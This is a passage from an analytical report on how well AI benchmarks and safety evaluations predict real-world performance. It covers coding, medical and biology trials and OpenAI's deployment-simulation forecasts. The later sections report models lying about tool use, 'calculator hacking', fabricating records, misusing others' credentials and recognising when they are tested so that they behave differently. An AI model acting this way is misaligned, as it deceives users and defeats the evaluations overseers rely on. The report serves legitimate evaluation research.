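The claims have also changed. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies could no longer claim that their models were unable to give such help, so they had to claim that the safeguards would stop people from getting it. A test of a model's knowledge of biology can't support that claim.

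Beam's developer compared its model with one that people could already use. This can show that a release adds little risk, but not that the overall risk is low. If each new model helped novices 5 percent more than the last, and each developer reported only that difference, every release would look acceptable, yet the amount of help would double after 15 releases. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as novices who have only an internet search engine.

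## Whether capability scores predict performance in real use

To find out whether capability scores predict performance in real use, researchers would need to test many AI systems, use each one for real work, and compare the test scores with the results. The systems might be out of date by the time the study ended, so researchers have mostly done only part of this. They have compared one test with another, asked experts to judge work that passed an automatic test, or watched people use a system that had already scored well.

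ImageNet scores overstated how accurately models would classify new photographs, but still ranked the models correctly. A test like that can help a customer choose between two systems, but it could badly mislead a hospital deciding whether either is accurate enough to use.

### From one test to another

A competition for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools, allows a direct comparison of rankings. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*. The competition drew 149 teams, whose agents worked on problems in maintaining industrial equipment. Teams appeared on a public leaderboard, and the organisers also scored agents on a hidden evaluation. Patel and colleagues compare the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

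ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of teams, and d is the difference between a team's two ranks. If four teams finish first, second, third and fourth in public but second, first, fourth and third on the hidden tasks, each d is 1 and ρ is 0.6. (Tied scores need a slightly different calculation.)

In the planning part of the competition, the correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams, so the public ranking was a fairly good guide to the hidden one, although average scores fell by 11.3 points. The 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so a public test that separated them more finely might have been a better guide.

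In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. With so few teams, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking could have been moderately useful or misleading. Patel and colleagues call this result "suggestive only". The hidden evaluation was also a test, so neither figure measures how well the agents would do in a factory.

Patel and colleagues propose judging leaderboards by predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between a system's rank on the original tasks and its rank on different ones. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to choose the different tasks:

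- Hold back a random sample of the same benchmark.
- Hold back a whole category, such as hydraulic pumps, and check whether a ranking based on the other equipment still applies.
- Reword the original tasks, rename the equipment or add irrelevant details, none of which should affect a system that can really do the work.

A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't be used to rank the individual systems. For that, they suggest a score:

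PV = α × average score − β × variation in rank − γ × spread of scores across tasks

The variation in rank is how much a system's position changes between the three kinds of new task, and α, β and γ are weights. Systems that do well consistently score higher. But researchers can't calculate the score until they have run the new tasks, and they would estimate the weights by fitting the score to the rankings on some of those tasks. A good match would then be partly accommodation, and they would need another set of tasks to test whether the score predicts anything.

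Patel and colleagues also state what would prove them wrong. For example, they would withdraw their complaint about leaderboards if rankings on old and new tasks correlated at 0.85 or more in most of their comparisons. They ran no new experiments and admit that the existing evidence is too limited to confirm their position. The planning result is also inconclusive, because its confidence interval extends to about 0.85.

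Developers who use precursor tests as an early warning also depend on one test predicting another. In May 2024, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, built precursor tests for scheming, which means deceiving or working against the people in charge to pursue some other goal. It published tests of scheming itself in December 2024. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares 22 models' results on both sets of tests.

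The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful predictors, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo Research tried many pairs of thresholds and often found models that stayed below the warning level on the precursor tests but exceeded the limit on the later tests. It judged the precursor tests clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions and recommended testing a dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

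Precursor scores also correlated at 0.82 with a general index of model capability, so they may have added little predictive value beyond that index, which developers could already look up. Apollo Research calls this a small piece of evidence and now thinks the tests behind it could be much better. The scheming tests also partly measured propensity, which a capability test can't be expected to predict.

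### What different benchmarks have in common

If scores on many benchmarks depend mainly on one underlying ability (a common factor, in statistics), a model's results on old benchmarks should help predict its results on a new one. Apollo Research cites work by Ruan and colleagues as showing that specific capabilities typically correlate well with general ones.

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. A benchmark that specifically measures reasoning should rank models more like other reasoning benchmarks do than like knowledge benchmarks do. But for capability benchmarks, the rankings often agreed as closely between groups as within them.

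If benchmark scores share a common factor, a "reasoning" score may measure little that is specific to reasoning, which weakens its construct validity. A common factor would still help predict one benchmark score from another, since a model that ranks high on a knowledge benchmark would probably rank high on a reasoning benchmark too.

However, Desai and colleagues tested a very wide range of models. The smallest had half a billion weights and the largest had 685 billion. A customer usually chooses between a few of the best models, where range restriction makes the correlation weaker. For example, suppose every benchmark score is 0.9 times general ability plus something specific to that benchmark, with both ability and scores scaled to have a variance of 1 across all models. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then:

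correlation = 0.81 × v / (0.81 × v + 0.19)

Here v is the variance of general ability among the models being compared. For all models, v is 1 and the correlation is 0.81. If the standard deviation of general ability is a third as large among the leading models, v is 1/9 and the correlation falls to 0.32. The same benchmarks could therefore be very useful for telling strong models from weak ones but of little use for choosing between two strong ones.

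Some of the agreement may also come from how the benchmark questions are written and scored. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with similar designs sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. The researchers also left out tasks that need more than one exchange with the model, so their results don't show whether the same ability explains success in long projects.

The safety benchmarks showed much less agreement. Rankings on benchmarks of the same safety concept often correlated only weakly, possibly because their creators understood the concept differently. For example, model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, were more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A model with a higher BBQ accuracy score may therefore only be better at reasoning, rather than less biased. According to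 Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported in recent commercial releases.

A benchmark also can't rank the best models once they all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and concluded that nearly half were saturated, meaning they could no longer reliably separate the top models. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

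The figure of nearly half depends on how they estimated random error. They gave extra questions less weight than the usual formula does, so that huge benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. A 400-question benchmark counts as if it had 20. If the best model scores 90 percent on it and the fifth-best scores 85, their saturation index is about 0.8 out of 1, which they class as high. Counting all 400 questions would give about 0.01, near the bottom of their "low" range. When they tried the usual formula, their benchmarks stayed in much the same order of saturation, but only 18 percent kept the same classification. So their study is better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many have stopped being useful.

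### Forecasting success on a particular task

A user can't tell from an overall score of 70 percent whether a model will succeed at a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe, a method for predicting this. ADeLe describes each task by how much it demands of various abilities and compares those demands with the model's past performance.

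ADeLe has 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. A language model follows written instructions to rate each question from 0 to 5 on every scale, according to *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of the same scales to choose smaller sets of test questions. A long arithmetic problem might get 4 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other people. If the model being tested has usually solved problems rated 2 for quantitative reasoning but rarely those rated 4, it will probably fail the arithmetic problem.

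The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. They then trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer correctly. They also tested it on kinds of questions that were not in its training data, and compared it with a small language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions.

On these unfamiliar questions, the random forest's probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 points for the language model's. For example, among questions to which the random forest assigned a 70 percent chance of success, the AI model typically answered about 70 percent correctly.

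Forecasts that are well calibrated in this sense can still be useless for deciding which questions to give a model. If a model answers 60 percent of all questions correctly, forecasting a 60 percent chance for every question is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong. On a separate measure of how well forecasts make that distinction, the random forest was only slightly better than the language model.

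ADeLe is some of the best evidence in favour of capability tests, because it forecasts results on questions unlike those used to build it and gives a reason for each forecast. It also shows why an average can mislead, since two benchmarks with the same name may make different demands. But it only forecasts whether a model will answer questions on another benchmark correctly. An employer using it would have to rate the tasks its staff do, then check whether the forecasts remain accurate for tasks that last several days or have no answer key.

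### Code that passes the tests

In programming, researchers have compared test results with the judgement of people who would have to use the work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In a real project, maintainers decide whether to accept a change, and they also care about things the tests don't cover, such as whether others can understand the code.

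METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 of the agents' contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. If 60 of an agent's 100 changes pass the tests, a project might therefore accept about 30.

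The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainers and revise the work. METR's result therefore describes what a user gets without giving feedback or trying to draw out better work. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

The result also does not show whether the test ranks agents correctly. If maintainers accept half of every agent's passing work, the order stays the same. But suppose one agent passes 60 tests and maintainers accept 55 percent of that work, while another passes 70 and they accept 45 percent. The first agent produces 33 acceptable changes and the second about 32, so the agent with the lower score is slightly more useful.

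SWE-bench scores can also be too low. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would make their scores too high. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

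OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains how such faults arise. Programmers originally wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. An agent sees only the written problem and may solve it correctly in a way the tests don't allow for.

As with CORE-Bench, the scaffold and other testing conditions also affect the scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 the research institute improved its scaffold, changed the testing environments and revised the limits on how much text a model could process. Scores for the same models rose significantly.

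Faulty tests reject good work on some problems, and tests that are too narrow accept poor work on others. An agent's total score can therefore be right even though some of its solutions were graded incorrectly, much like the groundwater models that fitted the data because their errors offset each other. Replacing automated tests with an AI grader may not help much. In one benchmark that Patel and colleagues describe, AI graders had an agreement score of 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts.

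### People asking for medical advice

Many systems are useful only if a person can get the right answer from them and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

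The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
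| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using any of the models named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group, which had no model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants with and without a model chose the correct course of action at about the same rate, around 43 percent of the time.

The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 participants added more later. The models also gave people several possibilities, about a third of which were correct. Participants were not much good at telling which ones to believe, since their final choices were correct only slightly more often than that.

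Bean and colleagues then checked whether scores on MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, could have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same medical conditions. Scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on questions about a condition, but fewer than 20 percent of its users answered correctly.

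Simulated patients weren't much better at predicting how real people would do. The researchers had another language model play the participant, and it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. Its success on a given problem had no clear relationship with how often real people named the condition, and only a weak one with whether they chose the right action. On most problems, the simulated patients chose correctly in either all ten attempts or none, while real people varied.

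This is strong evidence that a high medical score doesn't guarantee good results for the public. It is weaker evidence about how well scores rank models, because the correlations compare medical problems rather than models, and the study had only three models. MedQA could be bad at predicting which problems confuse people but still identify the model that helps them most. Command R+ did worst when given the full description and best in conversation, but the reversal may be chance because the margins of error in conversation overlap.

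The participants were also not ill, and the conditions were mostly common ones that people could look up. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now about two years old. Newer models would probably get higher benchmark scores, but the study gives no reason to assume that their users would improve by the same amount.

### Novices in a laboratory

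Studies of novices doing biology tasks give different results on a computer and in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. People with a model clearly beat those who had only the internet on most benchmarks, except for a long-form virology test, where the two groups did about equally well.

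In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' correct answers translate into success in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and leading mid-2025 models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

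The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks. Four people with AI access did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). So few people finished that this doesn't show the models were useless, since two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

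Other results slightly favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, though this difference could be chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range is evidence against a very large effect, at least for these people and models.

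Models had beaten experts on biology benchmarks, so many people expected a bigger effect. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often don't know what to ask and can't spot a wrong answer. Participants had trouble getting correct DNA sequences from the models, and 40 percent of those with AI access never uploaded an image to one. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does.

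The trial supports the warning that a high biology score may not translate into laboratory success, which also takes tacit knowledge. But the researchers made the work easier in some ways than it would be for someone working alone, by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, because models improve and people get better at using them. A determined person with better software might also get more from the same models.

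### Programmers at work

METR ran a trial with experienced programmers in early 2025, when AI systems could already solve many benchmark problems. The programmers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

METR (2026) later reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 new programmers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

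METR considers these figures unreliable because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose all of a programmer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 60 percent on half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 30 percent. If the programmer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 20 percent.

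METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made programmers less willing to give up AI. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than the trial measured, but it can't say by how much. The change since early 2025 fits the view that systems with higher scores are more useful, although programmers also had more time to learn to use them. The first trial is still good evidence that a system could do well on benchmarks while slowing down experts on familiar code, but it is poor evidence about programmers using AI in 2026.

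### How common the gap is

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from fields such as healthcare, education and software in which systems tested well but disappointed in use. One is a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in its developer's validation, but it missed 67 percent of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18 percent of patients.

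The cases show that the problem occurs in many fields, but not how often, because the list leaves out systems whose test results predicted real performance well. Mondal and Bhardwaj want developers to measure whether people can do more after using a system, including whether they can do more later without its help. This would catch a teaching tool that helps students finish exercises but leaves them knowing less. It would also take much longer than running a benchmark.

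Even a study of ten systems would leave a lot of doubt about a benchmark's predictive validity. If the study found a correlation of 0.5 between benchmark scores and users' results, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86. Researchers could get a more precise estimate by combining trials, but only if the trials measured users' success in similar ways.

### Which claims these results affect

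These studies most weaken capability claims that are really about what people will achieve with a system. The medical models could identify conditions from a full description, but the broader claim that they could help the public identify conditions proved wrong, at least for those models. To make that broader claim, a developer needs a trial with the intended users.

Claims that one system is better than another have more support. The planning competition and the agreement between capability benchmarks both suggest that a large difference in scores on one test often holds on other tests. A small difference between two leading systems is much weaker evidence that one is better. Neither the competition nor the agreement between benchmarks shows which system people would do better with.

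The studies are less useful for judging claims that a system can't do something dangerous. Scores overstated performance in the medical and laboratory trials, but faulty tests and poor scaffolds can also make scores too low, so a low score doesn't establish that a system is safe. Apollo Research's result is the most relevant to such claims, because a developer relying on its precursor tests could have missed models that did well on the later tests.

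Forecasts like ADeLe's could help support claims about how often a system will do something if the developer knew which tasks people would give it. Suppose a system succeeds at 90 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones. Its overall success rate will be 78 percent if a fifth of its users' tasks are hard, but only 42 percent if four-fifths are. A benchmark score doesn't show what share of users' tasks will be hard. Nor can developers tell from a forecast of success how often a system will misbehave.

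## Whether safety tests predict behaviour after release

A model that works well may still lie to some users, write abusive messages or claim to have done work it skipped. Developers test for such behaviour before release, but questions designed to provoke it don't show how often it will occur in response to ordinary ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's researchers tried in 2026 to forecast these rates and then check the forecasts.

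Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for recognising each kind, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
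5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to look up the population of Lyon. The researchers would keep the conversation up to that request but replace GPT-5.2's answer with one written by the newer GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 reported a search result it had made up, the reply would count towards the forecast for lying about tools. If 20 in every 100,000 simulated replies did this, the researchers would forecast the same rate for replies to real users.

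The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who had let OpenAI use their data. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so the main results provide little evidence about those uses.

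Another model, GPT-5, counted cases of misbehaviour both before and after release. The forecasts therefore predict the rate GPT-5 will measure, which may differ from the new model's true rate. If GPT-5 missed half of all deceptive replies both times, a forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

### Whether misbehaviour rose or fell

OpenAI already had a test to compare with the simulation, called Challenging Prompts, which uses real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model misbehaves on more of them than the last one did, a developer might expect more misbehaviour after release.

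Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of harmful content across three changes of model. In 13 of these 27 cases, the rate of harmful content in real use changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54 percent).

In five of the 13 cases, the simulation was right and the Challenging Prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. But three of the five concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts, so those prompts gave no forecast. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

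A developer also can't know before release which rates will change 1.5-fold. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times (74 percent) and the Challenging Prompts 16 times (59 percent). This smaller advantage is closer to what a developer could expect from a new set of forecasts.

Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. They analysed the other three releases afterwards, when they could already have known the results.

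### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

For 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three models), forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is the same distance.

That correlation is weaker evidence for the simulation than it appears, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both presented invented facts hundreds of times and produced extremist content fewer than five times. Using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged as a forecast for GPT-5.4 gives a correlation of about 0.87 with GPT-5.4's published rates, compared with about 0.88 for the simulation. By this measure, the simulation had almost no incremental validity over the earlier model's rates.

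The individual forecasts differed much more. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

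The simulation clearly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often. But it also forecast a sharp fall in calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate instead more than tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

To compare the two sets of forecasts overall, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty:

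penalty = −[q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the actual rate, both as shares of all replies. For any actual rate, the penalty is smallest when the forecast equals it. The simulation had a smaller penalty than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly larger. The p-value was 0.66, so the study provides no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

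The simulation's loss to the no-change forecast does not show that it was useless. The penalty depends heavily on common behaviours. The simulation underestimated the rate of invented facts by a factor of 2.5, and this added more to its penalty than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking. It would have beaten the no-change forecast if invented facts were left out, and lost by much more if the comparison left out lying about tools, which it forecast well. Because leaving out one behaviour can reverse the result, the average is a poor guide to how the method will do next time.

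The simulation predicted rates more accurately than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This pattern suits a developer who wants a warning system, because warnings are useful mainly when something changes. The simulation would still have given some false alarms about behaviours that hardly changed.

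The GPT-5.4 forecasts also went through several versions. The researchers registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but, by their account, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation, and they corrected them. The table gives the p-values at each stage, where a lower value is stronger evidence for the simulation:

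| Version | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts after the change to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first row contains forecasts in the everyday sense, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative. The April forecasts were still use-novel, because nobody had fitted them to the outcomes. Williams and colleagues say the final comparison with the Challenging Prompts shouldn't count as confirmation, since they made the corrections after seeing the results. That comparison also covers only nine behaviours, so it could easily miss a real advantage or exaggerate a small one.

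The researchers work for OpenAI and studied OpenAI's models, using conversations that outsiders can't see. They published corrections that weakened their own case, which is a good reason to trust the figures, but an independent team would still need to repeat the study on another company's models.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because people asked GPT-5.4 different things from what they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation didn't reproduce how GPT-5.4 works in ChatGPT. To separate these causes, the researchers took users' conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and had GPT-5.4 answer again inside the simulation. If the simulation were faithful, misbehaviour would be about as common in the new replies as in the original ones.

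For some behaviours it didn't, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed. They won't know whether the fix works until they forecast another model's behaviour.

Changes in users' requests had only a small effect between these models, and mattered less than the faults in the simulation. This eases a worry, similar to Lucas's about economic policy, that people might use a new model differently and so make old conversations a poor guide. But the models were fairly similar, and the researchers warn against assuming the effect would also be small for a model that can do something quite new.

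Misbehaviour rates also changed while a single model was in use, and for a typical behaviour this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent. A programming agent may use tools hundreds of times to read files, change code and send requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used a second model to simulate each tool's output, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff.

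The researchers then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated work and asked which was real. With the simplest version of the tool simulator, the model wrongly picked the simulated work 11.6 percent of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool use and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. But they had adjusted the simulator over eight rounds against this same judge, so a different model might detect flaws that this one missed.

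Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts made this way were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In about 64 percent of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave less. That is accurate enough for an outside auditor to use as a rough check, but not to choose between two models with similar results.

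The simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their search of simulated replies would have caught it before release. But this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common and already known to them. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

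### When a model can tell that it is being tested

OpenAI's researchers also wanted to reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by using real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains how this awareness can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

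Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked whether each record came from a test or from ordinary use. The copies classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from standard tests as tests, along with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. They relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations they misclassified involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

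These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but it may not have been thinking about tests while doing the work. The researchers therefore also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They found such statements in 26.8 percent of cases in a set of tests for scheming and in 0.018 percent of real conversations.

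Most of that 26.8 percent comes from one test, in which a model has an opportunity to sabotage safety research. This test accounted for about 6,000 of the 10,000 cases, and GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 44 percent of those 6,000. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned being tested. An average across many tests can therefore hide which results evaluation awareness might have affected.

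A broader measure is metagaming, which OpenAI defines as a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the situation it has been given, such as how someone will grade its answer. Metagaming appeared in 62 percent of the scheming cases and 76 percent of those in tests for exploiting flawed grading, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations. It isn't limited to safety tests, since it appeared in 29 percent of cases from SWE-bench.

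A model can also notice a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that Beam mentions being tested about as often in most safety tests as in real use, but warns that silence doesn't prove that a model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found patterns in each that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This is evidence that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects their behaviour.

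The problem of models recognising tests seems to be getting worse. OpenAI's December 2026 post on measuring alignment says that a test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to the post, models can recognise even a deployment simulation if a simulated tool gives an inconsistent reply. OpenAI's system card for a newer model, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

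### Models that did worse in the test

In the same post, OpenAI reported that models that do a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in a comparable test. Most people would expect the opposite, that a model would behave better when it knows someone is watching.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) is a study of how agents respond when they meet a warning or restriction during a long task. It compares their behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar situations from records of real work with Codex. All six models did worse in the test than in real use.

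According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The agents mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 24 percent of real-use cases, depending on the model.

The explanation seems to be what the agents thought the test was for. Agents that correctly guessed they were supposed to respect warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material a model reads, succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for such an attack has good reason to ignore it, and can fail the test as a result.

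That comparison alone wouldn't prove that the guess caused the failure, because the cases that agents misread may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told agents about the test. Naming the right purpose raised success rates substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered them. Telling agents only that this was a test made no significant difference.

Another experiment fits this explanation. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models answered questions about whether to go to war. All 20 became less willing to start one when the prompt stated that it was testing their alignment. That statement strongly suggests which answer the tester hopes for, unlike a bare statement that this is a test.

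A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also make a test too optimistic. *SayDo* (2026) examined language models controlling simulated robots, including in tasks that could hurt someone. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. The two other models with published weights also acted unsafely less often when they mentioned a possible test. But suspicion was not assigned at random, so it may not have caused the difference. A crudely designed hazard might make a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse.

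A developer therefore has to measure the effect of evaluation awareness separately for each test, instead of correcting every score by a fixed amount. It can do this either by comparing the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in real use or by changing what the model believes about the test.

OpenAI says that models with better scores on the warnings test still tended to do better in real use. Gaps of such different sizes between test and real use could nevertheless reverse the order of two models, as different acceptance rates could for programming agents. The ranking result is encouraging, but it comes from only six models and roughly matched situations, and could easily change as more models are added.

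OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which repeatedly alter a task to try to make a model misbehave. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Such a search can show that a model is capable of a failure, but not how often users will encounter it, because the auditors choose the situations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

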